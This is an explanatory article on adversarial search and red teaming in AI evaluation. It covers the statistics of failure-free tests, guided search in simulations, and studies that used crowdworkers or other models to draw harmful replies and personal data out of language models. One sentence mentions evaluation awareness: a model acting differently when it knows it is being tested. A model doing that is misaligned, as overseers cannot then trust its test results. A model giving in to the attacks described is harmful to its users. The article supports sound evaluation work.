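# Adversarial search for rare failures in AI evaluation, and how test conditions are reported

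## What a test without failures can and cannot show

Adversarial search in artificial intelligence (AI) evaluation is the practice of choosing test inputs because they are likely to make a system fail. Companies, government institutes and independent laboratories use it because some of the failures that matter most are very rare. A chat assistant that gives a dangerous answer once in a million conversations will pass almost any test of a few thousand questions, but if it holds five million conversations a day, it will give such an answer about five times a day. The same organizations run a related search for the best performance a system can reach when they want to know what skilled or hostile users could do with it.

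A pharmacy's chat assistant can illustrate the terms. A *failure* is an output or action that meets a stated definition of unacceptable behaviour, such as an answer that recommends more than the maximum dose on a medicine's leaflet. Someone has to write the definition first, because the *grader* (the person, program or model that decides whether an output counts as a failure) has no other basis for deciding. The *input distribution* is the population of inputs from which the tests are drawn and to which a result applies. In this example, it is the questions that the pharmacy's customers type in over a year. The *failure rate* is the share of uses, over that distribution, that end in a failure. If 20 in every 100,000 customer questions get an overdose answer, the rate is 0.02%. The same assistant would face different questions on a hospital ward and would have a different failure rate there.

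A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test inputs with a fixed way of scoring, such as 500 dosing questions with a pharmacist's answers. NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes a system's accuracy on exactly those 500 questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, either of which an evaluator may want to measure. *Red teaming* is adversarial search by people or models who play an opponent or a difficult user, such as a customer who argues with every answer. The glossary of *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes red teaming as dynamic, unlike benchmarks, and "adversarial rather than population-representative". A *capability evaluation* measures what a system can do, as opposed to what it usually does. An evaluator might give a model good instructions and twenty attempts to repair a faulty program, and count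 it as capable of the repair if one attempt works. *Test conditions* are everything about the system, inputs, budget, environment and scoring that could change a result. For example, if a test finds no failures in June and the company replaces the model in July, the test conditions no longer match what customers use.

### Whether a failure exists, and how often it occurs

One reproduced case of the assistant recommending an overdose is enough to refute the claim that it never does. The case does not show how often customers would get such an answer, because the tester may have found a question that one customer in fifty asks or one that no customer will ask. The success rate of red-team attempts does not help much either. If 40 of 200 attempts produce an overdose recommendation, the rate among customers could still be a thousand times lower than the 20% among those attempts.

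A search that finds no failures gives evidence only about the inputs it could reach. Red-teamers who write in English and have one afternoon learn little about failures that appear in Turkish or after days of probing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the team's make-up, its instructions, the number of rounds and the model's access to tools can all change the outcome considerably, and teams with little access or few resources often miss bugs.

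*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from the research lab of the security company APIsec, proposes testing a search procedure on a reference model known to have the failure and recording how often the procedure finds it. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost none publish the success rate. The evaluator also needs to know how often the procedure breaks models of acceptable safety. Suppose it breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it then finds no failure in a new model, the odds that the model is acceptable rise by a factor of 9. If it instead breaks 85% of acceptable models, and still 90% of unsafe ones, finding no failure raises the odds by a factor of only 1.5. These numbers are illustrative, and the real rates are hard to measure, especially for acceptable models.

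### The arithmetic of a clean test

Let p be the chance that a single test ends in a failure, and suppose that this chance is the same for every test and that no test affects another. One test passes with probability 1 − p, and all n tests pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the chance of failure on each test, p, is one in a million, a thousand tests have a 0.1% chance of finding a failure and ten thousand have a 1% chance. Even a million tests have a 37% chance of finding none. Kaur tabulates the chance of seeing no failures, (1 − p)ⁿ, for several test sizes n, including 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, and 2,100, the size of the largest of the eight suites compared. The bottom row of the table here applies the same formula to a p of one in a million.

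| True failure rate | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

The same formula, solved for p, gives an upper limit on the failure rate after a test with no failures. If a clean run counts as surprising when its probability is below 5%, the largest p at which a clean run is not surprising satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand described it in 1983, and Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues reminded surgeons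 in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) that they could use it, for groups of more than 30 patients, to estimate the maximum risk of complications they had not yet seen.

A thousand tests without a failure give a 95% upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. At that rate, a million uses would produce about 3,000 failures. Lowering the bound to one in a million requires about three million tests without a failure.

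The bound is only an upper limit, and the assistant may have no such failure at all. The "95%" means that if the failure rate were above 0.3%, fewer than 5% of test runs of this length would be free of failures. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.3%. Estimating the probability of the system's future behaviour requires a prior belief about the system. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) works out the case of an observer whose prior reflects no knowledge of the program. After t hours without a failure, the chance of a further s hours without one is t/(t + s). If we count queries instead of hours, a thousand queries without a failure give an even chance of another thousand without one, and about a 0.1% chance of another million. An evaluator with good reasons to trust the system may start from a more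 favourable prior, but then nearly all of the final confidence comes from those reasons rather than from the thousand tests.

A test without failures is good evidence against common failures. By Kaur's formula, 520 prompts with no failures are about 14 times as likely if the failure rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%. The same result is only 1.3 times as likely if the rate is 0.05% as if it is 0.1%, which is close to no evidence for the lower rate.

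### What the bound assumes

The 3/n bound holds if the tests are independent and come from the same distribution as the uses, and if the system does not change. Tests are often not independent, because test makers write a modest number of templates and then vary the wording, and a model that handles one variant will probably handle the others. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tests in a family, such as the variants of one template, and ρ is the correlation within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so a thousand prompts carry about as much information as 294 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.3% to about 1%. Kaur, who applies the correction to AI benchmarks, treats it as a rough guide and recommends modelling the dependence directly for a published figure. In the extreme case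 of adaptive red teaming, where an expert plans each attempt in light of the last, Kaur counts a hundred attempts as one trial.

A change of distribution is a more serious problem, because a test without failures on one distribution sets no limit on the failure rate under another unless something links the two. All the failures may come from inputs that are common in real use but that the test almost never samples. Kaur compared two public benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks, which they were designed to do. Littlewood and Strigini described the same problem in conventional software. The same operating system is far more reliable at one site than at another,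 and they had no method for using the reliability measured at one site to predict reliability at another. Evaluation awareness is a further problem with AI, because a model that recognises it is being tested may behave differently even if the inputs are worded exactly as in real use.

Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a fix can introduce a new fault, and the only way they saw to regain full confidence was to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. By the same reasoning, a developer who retrains a model after a red-team finding cannot simply count the old version's failure-free tests as evidence about the new one.

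The arithmetic also assumes that the grader catches every failure. When a medical trial finds no adverse events, reviewers who follow the guidance in *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* have to ask how thorough the detection was, how many patients took part and for how long. If a grader misses half of all failures, the bound doubles, to 0.6% in the example of a thousand tests.

### Rare inputs and rare outputs

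A failure can be rare because the input that triggers it is rare. For example, the pharmacy assistant might always confuse micrograms with milligrams for a little-used drug that one customer in a million asks about. A failure can also be a rare output to an ordinary input. Thousands of customers might ask how much ibuprofen they can take, and the assistant might get one answer in a million wrong.

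Conventional software mostly fails on rare inputs. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli explained that a program is either correct or incorrect for a given input and internal state, and that its failures look random only because its inputs arrive in an unpredictable sequence. There are exceptions. In *AI Red Teaming*, a post for the US cybersecurity agency CISA, Spring and Bawa recall the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software led to several deaths in the 1980s. The flaw was a race condition, an error in the order of operations that appears unpredictably and is often hard to reproduce.

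With language models, variation in the output is normal, because the software usually picks each next word by a weighted random draw. The *per-query failure probability* is the chance that one fixed input leads to a failure when the system answers it afresh. The failure rate is then the average of these probabilities over the input distribution:

failure rate = sum over inputs x of (share of uses in which x occurs) × (per-query failure probability of x)

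A failure rate of one in a million can mean that the model always fails on one input in a million, or that it fails once in a thousand answers on one input in a thousand. Repeating a question is the obvious way to look for the ibuprofen answer, but it would expose the drug confusion only if the tester had already thought of that drug.

Evaluators who take one answer per prompt can misjudge even fairly common failures. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), researchers collected 20 answers to each prompt from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, while varying the random seed and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the word choice is. The verdict from a single answer disagreed with the majority verdict on about 7.5% of prompts. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that estimates of a prompt's failure probability settled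 after roughly 20 to 50 samples. That is a reasonable number for prompts that fail fairly often but far too few for rare failures, since 50 clean answers to one prompt are still consistent with a per-query failure probability of nearly 6%.

It can be unclear what a published figure measures. Kaur gives the example of the model card (the developer's summary of tests and limits) for Claude 2, an early model from the AI company Anthropic. Four of 328 prompts, or 1.2%, drew a response that the evaluators scored as more harmful than a fixed refusal. They sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card does not give the number of harmful ones, so the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience, is unknown.

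### Where the problem arose before AI

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the search for weaknesses to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency used red teams to probe classified computer systems. AI took the method from computer security and inherited the problem that when a failure emerges only in rare situations, a red team often has no idea how to look for it (*From Firewalls to Frontiers*, 2025).

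Aircraft engineers faced the problem of demonstrating very low failure rates. The most familiar requirement for civil airliners was fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour, which formally excluded software faults. Littlewood and Strigini did not think this number absurd, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years. Butler and Finelli calculated how long testing would take to demonstrate reliability of this order. If a system has a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing in a ten-hour mission, a single copy would run for about 1.14 million years, on average, before its first failure. With ten thousand copies tested at once, the first failure would still take an average of about 114 years to appear.

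Both pairs of researchers looked for ways around the limits of testing. One idea was to have separate teams write versions of the same program and let the versions vote, in the hope that they would fail independently. Butler and Finelli report that Knight and Leveson tried this with 27 versions and a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini found that a developer's good record on earlier products supports only modest claims about the next one, and that a mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the system, which may not match the real world. Combining all the evidence helped, but by much less than the several orders of magnitude required.

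Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can run much faster in testing. Language models partly fit this description, since testers can put many questions to many copies at once. Three million queries without a failure are enough to bound the failure rate at one in a million, and the main difficulties in running them are money and grading the answers. But suppose a system answers a billion queries a day and its developer wants to show that a certain failure will happen less than once a year. The failure rate must then be below one in 365 billion, and representative testing would take about a trillion queries without a failure. For failures that rare, evaluators have to pick inputs that are likely to cause them, or estimate the rate less directly than by counting failures.

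## Guided search compared with random testing

Random testing spends most of its runs on inputs the system handles easily. In a guided search, the tester uses the results of earlier runs to decide what to test next. Engineers developed many of these methods for aircraft, cars and robots, because a computer can simulate them thousands of times and record every crash without a human grader.

### The parts of a guided search

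A guided search needs a space of inputs, a signal of how close each test came to a failure, a rule for choosing the next input and a stopping rule. Suppose a tester wants to find questions that lead the pharmacy assistant to recommend an overdose. The space could be every combination of medicine, age, weight and symptom in a standard question. The signal could be the recommended dose as a share of the leaflet's maximum, so that 95% is closer to a failure than 40%. The tester could then take the question with the highest share so far, change one detail and ask again, stopping at the first answer above 100% or after 5,000 questions.

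These choices limit what the tester can find. If the standard question has no place for pregnancy, the search will never find a failure that depends on it. According to *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026), users of simulation-based searches generally define the space themselves instead of deriving it from crash records. The signal is limited too, because someone has to think of a kind of failure before measuring the distance to it. *Finding Unknown Unknowns using Cyber-Physical System Simulators (Extended Report)* (2025) proposes searching for rare behaviour instead. The method steers a simulated machine towards unusual sequences of internal states, some of which may be errors that nobody had specified.

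A pass-or-fail score gives a search little guidance when failures are rare. If the assistant fails on one question in 100,000, it will almost certainly pass a thousand questions in a row. The tester then has no reason to prefer one question over another, so the search is no better than random testing until the first failure. Even that failure shows little about what makes an input dangerous. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, had this problem with a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand but still fell about once in 110,000 attempts. They estimated that they would need far more than 300,000 attempts to collect enough falls to learn which starting poses were dangerous. They also ruled out standard rare-event methods such as the cross-entropy method, which needs a continuous score to shift the sampling step by step towards worse outcomes.

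### Learning from weaker versions of the same agent

To find rare failures, Uesato and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind used failures from earlier in training. They tested agents, programs that learn by trial and error how to act in an environment. An agent fails often at the start of training and rarely at the end, so the training records contain many failures by weaker versions.

The method has four steps:

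1. During training, the researchers record the starting condition of every episode (one attempt at the task), the stage of training, the amount of random noise in the agent's actions, and whether the agent failed. They discard the earliest records, when the agent failed very often.
2. They train a neural network on these records to predict the chance of failure from a given starting condition.
3. They draw a large batch of new starting conditions from the same distribution that random testing would use, and the network rates each one.
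4. They run the final agent only on the condition with the highest rating. If it does not fail, they draw a new batch and repeat.

Drawing a new batch of starting conditions each time protects against errors in the network's predictions. Repeating the condition predicted to be most dangerous would be the fastest way to find a failure if the predictions were exact, but an error could leave the tester repeating a harmless condition forever.

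The researchers tried the method on five driving agents and five humanoid agents. The driving agents steered a car in a racing simulator. Each starting condition was a track shape, and hitting a wall was a failure. The humanoid agents had to keep a simulated body with 21 joint movements standing. Each starting condition was a pose, and the agent failed if the head dropped below 0.7 metres. Each batch had 1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses. The table gives the median over the five agents, with the range in brackets, for the average number of episodes needed to find one failure. It also gives the number of episodes needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence.

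| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| One failure, guided search | 5 (3–11) | 33 (19–56) |
| One failure, random testing | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) |
| Failure rate, guided search | 750 | 15,000 |
| Failure rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |

The humanoid's random-testing figure is an average waiting time, so a tester who wants to be fairly sure of seeing a failure has to run more episodes than that. If each episode fails with probability p = 1/110,000, the chance of at least one failure in n episodes is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which reaches 95% after about 330,000 episodes. Training had taken fewer than 300,000, so a developer who ran as many random tests as training episodes could have seen no failures and concluded that the humanoid never fell.

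Guided search saved time by replacing most of the simulator runs with a faster prediction from a network. Random testing took an average of 77 hours to find a humanoid failure, while guided search took 6 minutes plus 70 minutes to train the network. The network rated about 330,000 poses in 33 rounds of 10,000, three times as many as random testing would run on average before a fall. Most of the advantage would disappear if a simulator ran as fast as the network.

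Estimating a failure rate from a guided search is harder than finding one failure, because the tester must reweight the results to correct for deliberately picking dangerous conditions, and needs examples of every important kind of failure. The savings in the table are therefore smaller for rates, about 14-fold in driving and 34-fold for the humanoid. To find the true rates, the researchers ran random testing for 5 million driving episodes and 20 million humanoid episodes.

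They also used the estimates to choose the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid agent, saved at different points in training. After random testing, 36 of the 50 had never failed, so the results gave no basis for choosing among those 36. Using the guided estimates, they picked a version more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

### Whether weaker versions fail in the same ways

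The method assumes that the final agent's failures resemble those of its weaker versions. Uesato and colleagues explain this with a simplified case in which the chance of failure is the product of two numbers, one for how dangerous the starting condition is and one for how weak the version is. The ranking of starting conditions by danger is then the same for every version. If an early version fails 100 times as often as the final one, its records contain 100 times as many failures, and the network learns the ranking about 100 times faster. The search uses only the ranking, so it can work even if the network badly misjudges how often the final agent fails. The researchers acknowledge that real agents do not fit this formula exactly.

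Their own experiments partly test this with a simpler search, which replayed the starting conditions on which the agent had failed during training, most recent first. For one of the five humanoid agents, replay found no failures, although random testing showed that some remained. In driving, fewer than 20 of the recorded conditions belonged to the test distribution, and none made the final agent crash. The agents had learned to handle those particular cases but still had the underlying weakness, and the network could still find new cases similar to the old ones. Replaying past failures is therefore much less useful than searching with a model of what they have in common.

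The failure rate estimates also support the assumption. They came close to the rates from millions of random episodes, which would be unlikely if the network had missed most of the ways to fail. But the margin was a factor of three, so an estimate that missed half of all failures would still fall within it. Uesato and colleagues also tried narrower margins, and guided estimation still did better than random testing.

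Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, used training records in a similar way but chose inputs differently. Their tool, Indago, alters a starting condition step by step to raise its predicted chance of failure, whereas Uesato and colleagues picked the best of a random batch. In three simulated tasks (parking, walking and driving), Indago found 50% more failures, and the failures were 78% more diverse. Biagiola and Tonella explain how an old failure can lead to a new one. An agent that has learned to park from a position where it once failed might fail again if the car starts out facing the opposite way. They also point out that some training failures come from the random actions that agents take to explore, so the starting condition may not have been the cause.

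If the assumption is wrong, the search misses any failure that appeared only late in training. For example, the humanoid might learn a new way to recover its balance in the last hours of training that makes it fall from a twisted stance earlier versions held easily. The records show success from that stance, so the network gives it a low rating and the search tests other poses. With a limited number of runs, estimates of the failure rate will also often be too low. This is a realistic concern because some later versions among the 50 humanoids failed more often than earlier ones.

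Uesato and colleagues describe a precaution for estimating failure rates, in which the tester runs random testing alongside the guided search and uses the random estimate if random testing finds at least several failures. This takes at most twice as much testing as random testing alone. It protects against a misleading network only when failures are common enough for random testing to find, so it cannot reveal a late-appearing failure that happens once in a million episodes.

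### Searching for the most probable failure

Some systems can always be made to fail if their surroundings are hostile enough. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into a self-driving car's lane too late for any software to avoid a collision. A search that accepts any failure may return many cases like this. Adaptive stress testing instead looks for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure.

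*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an approaching aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing ACAS X to replace an older system, TCAS. The researchers defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. A model built from radar records of US airspace gave the probability of each pilot manoeuvre.

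The search controls the random events in the simulation, such as a pilot's decision to turn, and receives a score for each simulated encounter:

- at every step, it adds the logarithm of the probability of the events it chose;
- if the encounter ends in a near-collision, it adds a large fixed bonus;
- if the encounter ends safely, it subtracts the miss distance, which is how close the aircraft came to each other.

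The sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the product of the probabilities, so a more probable sequence gets a higher score. With a large enough bonus, any sequence that ends in a near-collision outscores any that ends safely, and the most probable near-collision scores highest. The miss distance measures how close a safe encounter came to a near-collision. Without it, safe encounters would differ in score only by their probability, and Lee and colleagues note that a good measure of distance can greatly speed up the search. They chose the events with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible sequences and runs more simulations on branches that have scored well, while still trying those it has rarely explored.

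The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and in 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. With the same computing time on the two-aircraft encounters, random simulation found none. The starting positions came from a set likely to lead to conflict, and the search then looked for the worst outcome, so the 18% is not a failure rate. For the other 82 encounters, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether a near-collision was impossible or the search had missed it. Mathematical verification can prove that no failure exists in a model of the system, but it becomes impractical for large and complex systems.

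The sequences it found were useful for diagnosis. In several of them, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the few seconds between the warning and the pilot's response, so a pilot who followed the advice climbed towards the other aircraft. In some three-aircraft encounters, all three received conflicting instructions and none moved away. The ACAS X developers already knew about this rare fault and were working on it. How realistic a "most probable" failure is depends on the probabilities in the model. For example, in other cases a pilot suddenly dived towards another aircraft. Lee and colleagues judged these even less likely than their model implied, because the simulation left out an earlier alert that ACAS X gives pilots.

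The researchers also ran the new and old systems side by side and searched for encounters in which only one of them failed. In 2,700 starting situations, they found 28 sequences in which ACAS X failed and TCAS did not, from 10 of the situations. The reverse search found 39 sequences from 22 situations. A developer can use this comparison to check whether a new version has weaknesses that the old one lacked, but the difference in counts does not measure how much safer ACAS X is. To estimate that, researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated large sets of encounters. In the largest set, of 75 million, the probability of a near-collision was about 4.4 in 10,000 with TCAS and 3.6 in 10,000 with ACAS X.

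*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) later extended the method to self-driving cars. It used deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to choose the events, and found failures that were more probable than those found by tree search, with less computation.

### Recent comparisons in simulated driving

Newer studies show that the result of a comparison can depend on the grader. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) repeated an experiment in which Haq and colleagues had found guided search better than random testing. The search controlled a car in front, a pedestrian and the weather, and tried to make a self-driving system break safety and traffic rules on three routes. On the straight route, it caused an average of 6.15 violations in four hours, compared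 with 1.7 for random testing.

Giamattei and colleagues found that the two methods detected collisions differently. The guided search used the simulator's collision sensors, but random testing counted a collision only if the calculated distance between two objects fell to zero, and that distance often stayed slightly above zero when objects collided. When random testing used the sensors too, it caused 6.2 violations on the straight route, and the methods did not differ significantly on any route.

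The guided search had also learned very little. It described each situation with 19 finely measured variables, so it almost never encountered the same situation twice and could not build on earlier attempts. It also wasted time pursuing collisions with fixed objects such as traffic signs, because the closeness signal for these was often high even though such collisions never happened.

The researchers then built a better search with a neural network that could generalise between similar situations, and gave it the single goal of causing a collision with the car in front. It caused about twice as many collisions as random testing on two routes and fewer on the third, which had a left turn. They rewarded the search for bringing the two cars closer together, which helps only if getting closer makes a failure more likely. On the third route, the search learned to steer the front car back towards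 the self-driving car without causing a crash. In random testing, the front car mostly drove straight into an obstacle and blocked the lane, and the self-driving car hit it.

Naziri, Stocco and colleagues (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, use near misses in drives that ended safely to guide the search for failures. Their tool, Foresee, predicts where nearby vehicles and pedestrians will go and ranks the moments when one of them might have crossed the self-driving car's path. It then reruns a short piece of the simulation around each of the riskiest moments, with the other vehicle swapped for a different model or its steering changed. In 34,416 simulations, the best version of Foresee found 129% more failures than a baseline that assessed risk at random, and found them 2.49 times as fast. The random baseline also started from existing drives,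 so the result measures the benefit of forecasting risk rather than Foresee's advantage over ordinary random driving. Unlike adaptive stress testing, Foresee does not weigh how probable its changes are, although it restricts them to what the simulator accepts as valid.

These gains are small next to the 200-fold and 3,000-fold reductions in testing that Uesato and colleagues measured in 2018, perhaps partly because the failures were more common. In the replication study, random testing caused between 5 and 15 violations in an average four-hour session, and guided search helps less when failures are that frequent. In the 2018 experiments, the reduction was larger for the humanoid, which fell once in 110,000 episodes, than for the driving agents, which crashed about once in 1,000. Two different tasks cannot establish a trend, but a larger reduction for rarer failures makes sense because the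 amount of random testing needed to find a failure rises in proportion to its rarity, while the amount needed with guided search depends mostly on the quality of its signal.

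## Red teaming of language models by people and by other models

A computer can measure the miss distance in a simulated aircraft encounter, but a conversation with a language model produces no such number, so someone has to read the answer and decide whether it was harmful. The inputs to search also include everything a person could type. Developers first relied on people who tried to make the models misbehave. They now also use other models to write the questions, hold the conversations and grade the answers.

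### An exercise from start to finish

A red-teaming exercise begins with a *threat model*, a description of the system, the people who use or attack it, what could go wrong and who would be harmed. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, treats the threat model as the core design choice because it determines which tests are fair and which answers count as harmful. In one of its examples, an outsider tries to get data from an office assistant that can read company email, so the testers need an attacker's skills. In another, an ordinary user acts on false advice from a general chatbot that knows some law. Here the testers need to ask questions as lay people do, and a lawyer needs to grade the answers.

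Suppose the threat model for the pharmacy's assistant is a customer who ends up taking too much of a medicine. The pharmacy hires ten testers, two of them pharmacists, because a tester who doesn't know the maximum dose can't recognise an overdose. It also decides what access they get, because testers who reach only the underlying model will miss failures that come from the pharmacy's instructions or its stock database, and may report failures that the finished product would block. CSET compares this to testing a bank's security. A red team with lockpicks can test the building, but lockpicks won't help it find out whether an employee would open the vault for a persuasive stranger.

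Red-teaming software should record every attempt, including those that fail. CSET reviewed 23 red-teaming tools and found that some kept full logs while others reduced a session to a few statistics, such as the share of attempts that succeeded. A reader can't check those statistics without the logs. More than half of the tools used an AI model as the grader. None had a built-in way for people to do the scoring, and CSET found nothing in the tools' documentation about how reliable the AI scores were.

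Suppose the pharmacy's testers make 4,000 attempts and the graders judge that 200 of the answers recommend an overdose. The team sorts these answers by cause. Some confuse micrograms with milligrams, some ignore a child's weight, and some overlook that two products contain the same ingredient. The developer can then fix the causes, which would remain after patching the 200 answers one by one.

After the repair, the team should repeat the recorded attempts, try new questions with the same cause, and search afresh for faults that the repair introduced. Repeating the recorded attempts is not enough. The driving agents of Uesato and colleagues no longer crashed on any of the recorded tracks but still had the underlying weakness. The team should also check that the assistant still answers ordinary dosing questions, since a model that refuses everything passes every overdose test. Bousetouane (2026)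 points out in *Human-on-the-Bridge* that a red team often finds a weakness in one version, but nobody tests the next version in the same way unless someone turns the finding into a reusable test. Bousetouane is affiliated with the maker of a tool that turns findings into such tests.

### The crowdworkers of 2022

The AI company Anthropic ran one of the first large red-teaming exercises with a fully published method, described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). The researchers recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States and collected 38,961 attacks. In each attack, a worker held an open-ended conversation with an AI assistant, usually of one to four turns, and tried to make it say something harmful. At every turn the interface showed two answers and the worker picked the worse one. This gave the worker two chances per turn to see a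 failure and also produced training data. The worker then rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). The researchers assigned the models at random and did not tell workers which one they had.

There were twelve models, in three sizes from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts in training). Each size came in four types:

- a plain language model;
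- the same model with a prompt of example conversations that show helpful, honest and harmless behaviour;
- a version with *rejection sampling*, in which the prompted model writes 16 answers and a scoring model picks the least harmful;
- a version with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which training pushes the model towards answers that the scoring model rates highly.

The example conversations made no clear difference, although the same group had earlier found them effective on a fixed set of test prompts. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that the fixed prompts were less adversarial than a person who keeps trying. The models that used rejection sampling were the hardest to break, partly because they gave evasive answers. The RLHF models became harder to break as they grew, while the other types showed no trend with size.

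The RLHF result appears in the scoring model's scores, but the workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with model size. The researchers had also trained the RLHF models to score well with this kind of scoring model, so the measure probably favoured them.

Workers reported a successful attack about 35% of the time. Three reviewers then rated 1,000 of the conversations on the same scale. The researchers, who had deliberately left "harmful" undefined, measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Among the original worker and the three reviewers, kappa was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or no success, and to at most 0.55 when they left out the original worker. They called this poor to fair agreement. Different raters could therefore have reported a noticeably different success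 rate for the same conversations.

The attacks were also less varied than their number suggests. About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of them. Workers earned a fixed sum for each set of five conversations, and some reused one template with different words. The comparison between models held when the researchers adjusted for the most prolific and most skilled workers, but this adjustment cannot account for attacks that nobody tried. No worker asked for harmful computer code, although the models had been trained partly on Python programs. In informal testing, the researchers found a successful type of attack that was missing from the dataset. Some workers asked about weapons and drugs, and the researchers did not know whether those workers could tell a dangerous answer from a wrong one.

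### Questions written by a model

Earlier in 2022, a group at DeepMind had replaced the human testers with a second language model. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, tested a chatbot built on Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. Another copy of Gopher wrote the questions, the chatbot replied, and a smaller model trained to recognise offensive language graded each reply. The researchers compared four ways of generating questions:

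1. In *zero-shot generation*, they asked the generator for a list of questions to ask someone and sampled from it until they had half a million different ones.
2. In *few-shot generation*, they added five of these questions to the request as examples, and favoured those that had drawn offensive replies.
3. In *supervised learning*, they trained the generator further on the questions that had drawn offensive replies.
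4. In *reinforcement learning*, they rewarded the generator for drawing offensive replies, and penalised it for moving too far from its original distribution of questions.

The half-million zero-shot questions drew offensive replies 3.7% of the time, or 18,444 failures. Few-shot generation drew them more often, with about the same variety of questions. Supervised learning drew them about as often as few-shot generation, but with less varied questions. With the weakest penalty, reinforcement learning drew an offensive reply more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible" because the generator had settled on one successful pattern. A somewhat stronger penalty gave questions about as difficult and varied as those of paid human testers.

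A generator that produces varied questions helps a developer find out what kinds of failure exist. One with a high hit rate but repetitive questions can still help test a repair, because it tries hundreds of variations on one weakness against the new version. Perez and colleagues sorted the zero-shot questions that caused failures into 100 clusters by their wording. In one cluster, the chatbot went along with questions that invited it to imagine acting without consequences, which suggested a gap in its prompt or training data.

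People and models also asked different kinds of questions. In the human-written set, 36% of the questions were offensive, compared with 2.3% of the zero-shot questions. The model therefore found many cases in which the chatbot was rude to someone who had asked something harmless. Of the 100 phrases that most often marked an offensive reply, 37 appeared nowhere in the human-written data.

Researchers can use the same procedure to look for other failures by changing the request and the grader. For privacy, the grader can be a simple program, which removes most of the disagreement that Ganguli and colleagues encountered. Perez and colleagues searched the replies to the half-million questions for runs of 13 or more words that also occurred in the training data, and found 1,709. From another 100,000 questions, written to ask for phone numbers, they got 3,206 replies that contained one. Some of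 the numbers belonged to real helplines, which the chatbot sometimes gave out in the wrong context. In another reply, it gave a hospital's number as its own.

Perez and colleagues did not claim that the method finds every failure. The generator produces more questions about subjects that are common in its training text, and the grader misses some failures and flags some harmless replies. They advised developers to examine small clusters as closely as large ones, because a failure that is rare among generated questions may be common among real users.

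### Investigators that hold whole conversations

Perez and colleagues also let the two models talk for up to 16 turns, and offensive replies became more frequent as the adversarial conversations went on. Later tools use such conversations to test models that can also read files, send email and run programs. In Anthropic's open-source tool *Petri* (2025), one model, the *auditor*, talks to the model under test, the *target*. A researcher starts an audit with a *seed instruction*, a short description of a situation and the behaviour to look for. The auditor then plays the user, invents documents and tool results, and adapts to the target's replies. It can rewind the conversation and try another direction. A third model, the *judge*, scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on 36 dimensions, such as deception of the user.

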